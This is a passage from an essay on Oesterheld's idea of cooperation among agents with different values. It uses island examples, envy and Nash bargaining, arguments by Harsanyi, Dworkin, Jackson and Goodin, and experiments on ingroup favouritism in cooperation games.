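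If only the Easterners are envious, the envy does not cancel out. The sum is *e* + 0.5*w*, so a unit of welfare for the Easterners counts twice as much as one for the Westerners, even though the weights are equal. Nash's solution still favours the Easterners. Suppose the islands can divide 12 units of welfare, and both get nothing if they disagree. Without envy, each gets 6. If the Easterners are envious, the product (*e* − 0.5*w*)*w* is highest when they get 8 and the Westerners get 4.

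Harsanyi argued in 1977 that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences like these, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill between people, and goodwill towards an envious person does not require us to help him harm someone else.

Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), objecting to *external preferences*, which concern what other people should get. He imagined healthy people who want scarce medicine to go to white patients rather than black patients who need it more. If a government counts these wishes, it fails to treat the black patients as equals. His objection also applies to generous wishes. If people who never swim want a new pool for the swimmers' sake, counting their wishes gives the swimmers more than their share of influence.

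A voluntary compromise can exclude envy only if the envious agents still gain from it. If the islands ignore the Easterners' envy and each takes 6, the Easterners' actual utility is 6 − 3 = 3. They would prefer the 8 and 4 division, but they still do better than without an agreement. If they disliked each unit of the Westerners' welfare as much as they valued a unit of their own, an equal division would be worth 0 to them, and they would have no reason to agree.

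The islands may have a common interest in excluding envy, because a rule that rewards it gives each a reason to encourage it or fake it. But Oesterheld thinks collaborators should consider all the preferences that guide one another's actions, including those that are not moral. An agent who leaves out preferences she disapproves of has evidence that others will leave out some of hers.

He gives a similar warning about correcting collaborators' values to what they would want if they were better informed. He imagines a mother who reasons that everyone would prefer her son to all other children if they had spent as much time with him as she has. An Easterner could likewise persuade herself that the Westerners would put the Easterners first if they understood them properly.

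A compromise can give fewer resources to wishes that favour one's own group, even when nobody opposes them. Suppose ten islands each have 1 unit to spend. Each values a unit spent on its own traditions at 0.75, and a unit spent on justice anywhere at 0.25. If every island spends its unit on its own traditions, each gets 0.75. If they all spend on justice, each gets 2.5. Oesterheld thinks a compromise would often shift resources towards shared concerns such as justice. The islands' traditions keep the same total weight, but justice gets the resources because all ten islands value each unit spent on it.

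He adds that the argument is weaker if people care about shared concerns only after securing a decent life for themselves. An eleventh island that cares only about its own traditions would lose by joining unless the others also did something for those traditions.

The Westerners can support a wish that each person be loyal to their own island, but they can't do much for a wish that everyone be loyal to the eastern island without giving up their own loyalties. Oesterheld makes a similar point about a Christian conservative who supports parental authority even when the parents are Muslims or extraterrestrials. Parfit draws the same distinction between the aims "that my children do not starve" and "that children do not starve".

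Distance also limits which wishes others can help with. Oesterheld notes that people who support legalising cannabis may still be uncomfortable if their own daughter smokes it. Collaborators in distant worlds can't affect the daughter, so they need to know only what her parents want for distant societies. The parents' wishes for her still count in their own decisions, but distant collaborators can't act on those wishes, however much weight they give them.

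### Looking after one's own

Equal weights do not require everyone to help everyone equally. Suppose Carol and Dan have one child each, and each parent can spend a day helping either child. The right kind of help is worth 10 to either child, and the wrong kind is worth nothing. Each parent chooses the right kind 90% of the time for their own child and 50% for the other's. The expected value of a parent's help is then 9 for their own child and 5 for the other's, so with equal weights, each should help their own child.

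In 1991 Frank Jackson defended consequentialism against the objection that it leaves no room for family and friends. He argued that we know the people close to us better, and that helping someone well often takes years of sustained attention. He compared this to policing a football crowd, where officers could roam around helping wherever they seem most useful, but may protect everyone better if each looks after one section. An officer can do this without thinking that the spectators in her section matter more than the others.

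Robert Goodin argued similarly in 1988 that our special duties to compatriots are a way of dividing duties we have to everyone. A crowded beach is safer if one lifeguard is responsible for rescues than if every swimmer rushes to help. States can divide responsibility for people in the same way.

This justification has limits. Suppose Dan's child has an urgent problem and the right help is worth 20. Carol can expect to provide 10 by helping him and only 9 by helping her own child. With equal weights, she should help Dan's child. But if she also counts his welfare half as much, she values that help at 5 and helps her own child instead. She has then counted nearness twice, in how much good she can do and in how much that good matters.

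Assigned responsibilities can also leave people without protection. Goodin emphasised that a refugee has no state to look after her, so responsibility for her falls on all states. When a state has too few resources to protect its citizens, he thought others should help.

When agents favour their own group, a compromise can require less of them than moral impartiality would. Suppose the eastern island has 9 units of resources and the western island has 1, and each island's welfare is the square root of what it receives. A fifth of anything sent to the other island is lost on the way. If each keeps its own resources, their welfare is 3 and 1. A planner who wanted the highest total welfare would send about 3.3 units west, which would change these to about 2.4 and 1.9. But if each island cares only about its own welfare, the Easterners have no reason to agree to this transfer, because the Westerners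 have nothing worth offering in return.

Among agents with different goals, it is less clear that each is best placed to serve its own goals. Gloor thinks people often are best placed to serve theirs, because they know more about the projects their values favour and are more motivated to pursue them. Oesterheld points out that such agents often first need the same things, such as money and political influence, which can be used for almost any purpose. He therefore expects agents to rarely have a strong comparative advantage in achieving their own goals. If he is right, common weights should lead people to do more for others than they would expect from thinking about parents and children.

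Gloor adds that an agent's comparative advantage may even lie in work that does nothing for her own values. If she does this work, she gives up everything she could have achieved for those values, so she needs to be especially confident that others are working for her values in the same way.

### How people treat their own groups

In 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided Bristol schoolboys into groups, supposedly according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asked them to allocate money to other boys. The boys favoured their own group, although membership meant almost nothing. They sometimes accepted less for their group to increase its lead over the other one, as envious people might.

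Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 effects from such research in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision towards an insider would be more cooperative than one towards an outsider roughly 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without favouritism. The evidence suggested that people were favouring insiders rather than trying to harm outsiders.

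Favouritism was weaker when one person alone decided how much to give another (0.19 standard deviations) than in social dilemmas, where each person's result also depended on what others did (0.42). This fits Toshio Yamagishi's theory that people treat a group as a system of indirect exchange, helping fellow members because they expect help from other members and want to be seen as worth helping.

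In a 2008 experiment, Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested this by varying who knew about the groups, which were again based on taste in paintings. Participants divided money with someone from their own group or another one. They were more generous to members of their own group when the recipient knew which group they belonged to, but not when only the giver knew. In an experiment published in 1993, Yamagishi and others found that favouritism also disappeared when participants received a fixed payment that nobody else's decisions could change.

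Francesco Guala, Luigi Mittone and Matteo Ploner obtained a similar result in 2013 with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Group membership consistently increased cooperation only when both players knew they belonged to the same group. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also found stronger favouritism across studies when both sides knew about the group memberships.

Later research on nationality fits this theory less well. Angelo Romano and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with 18,411 people from 42 countries and reported in 2021 that participants cooperated more with their compatriots. The effect was similar across countries. It also appeared whether decisions were public or private, so concern for reputation in the experiment can't be the whole explanation, although people may bring habits from situations where reputation matters. Nationality also means much more to people than a preference for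 Klee's paintings.

Superrational cooperation is one of three explanations that predict less favouritism in a prisoner's dilemma when Dan doesn't know that he and Carol are in the same group. Her choice to cooperate with a fellow member is then poorer evidence of what he will do, but she also has less reason to expect kindness from him and less reputation to protect. When Carol simply divided money, favouritism still depended on what the recipient knew. Correlated decisions can't explain that result, because Dan makes no decision for hers to be correlated with.

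An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992, gives somewhat better evidence of superrational reasoning. Only 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know. Oesterheld notes that this pattern makes sense if players treat their own choice as evidence of the other's, since it stops being evidence once they know the other's choice. But the usual explanation is that people reason badly under uncertainty, and Oesterheld doubts that most people reason superrationally in everyday life.

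These experiments are relevant to premise 3 because they suggest that people's favouritism depends partly on what they expect from others. They do not show whether people *should* favour their own group. Parfit's parents would also favour their own children in every country, and the children would be worse off as a result.

The effect sizes also don't measure the weights people give to one another. Suppose someone can give up 1 unit to give another person 2. If she counts insiders' gains at 0.55 times her own and outsiders' at 0.45, she always helps insiders and never outsiders. If she counts insiders' gains in full and outsiders' at 0.55, she is much more biased, but she always helps both.
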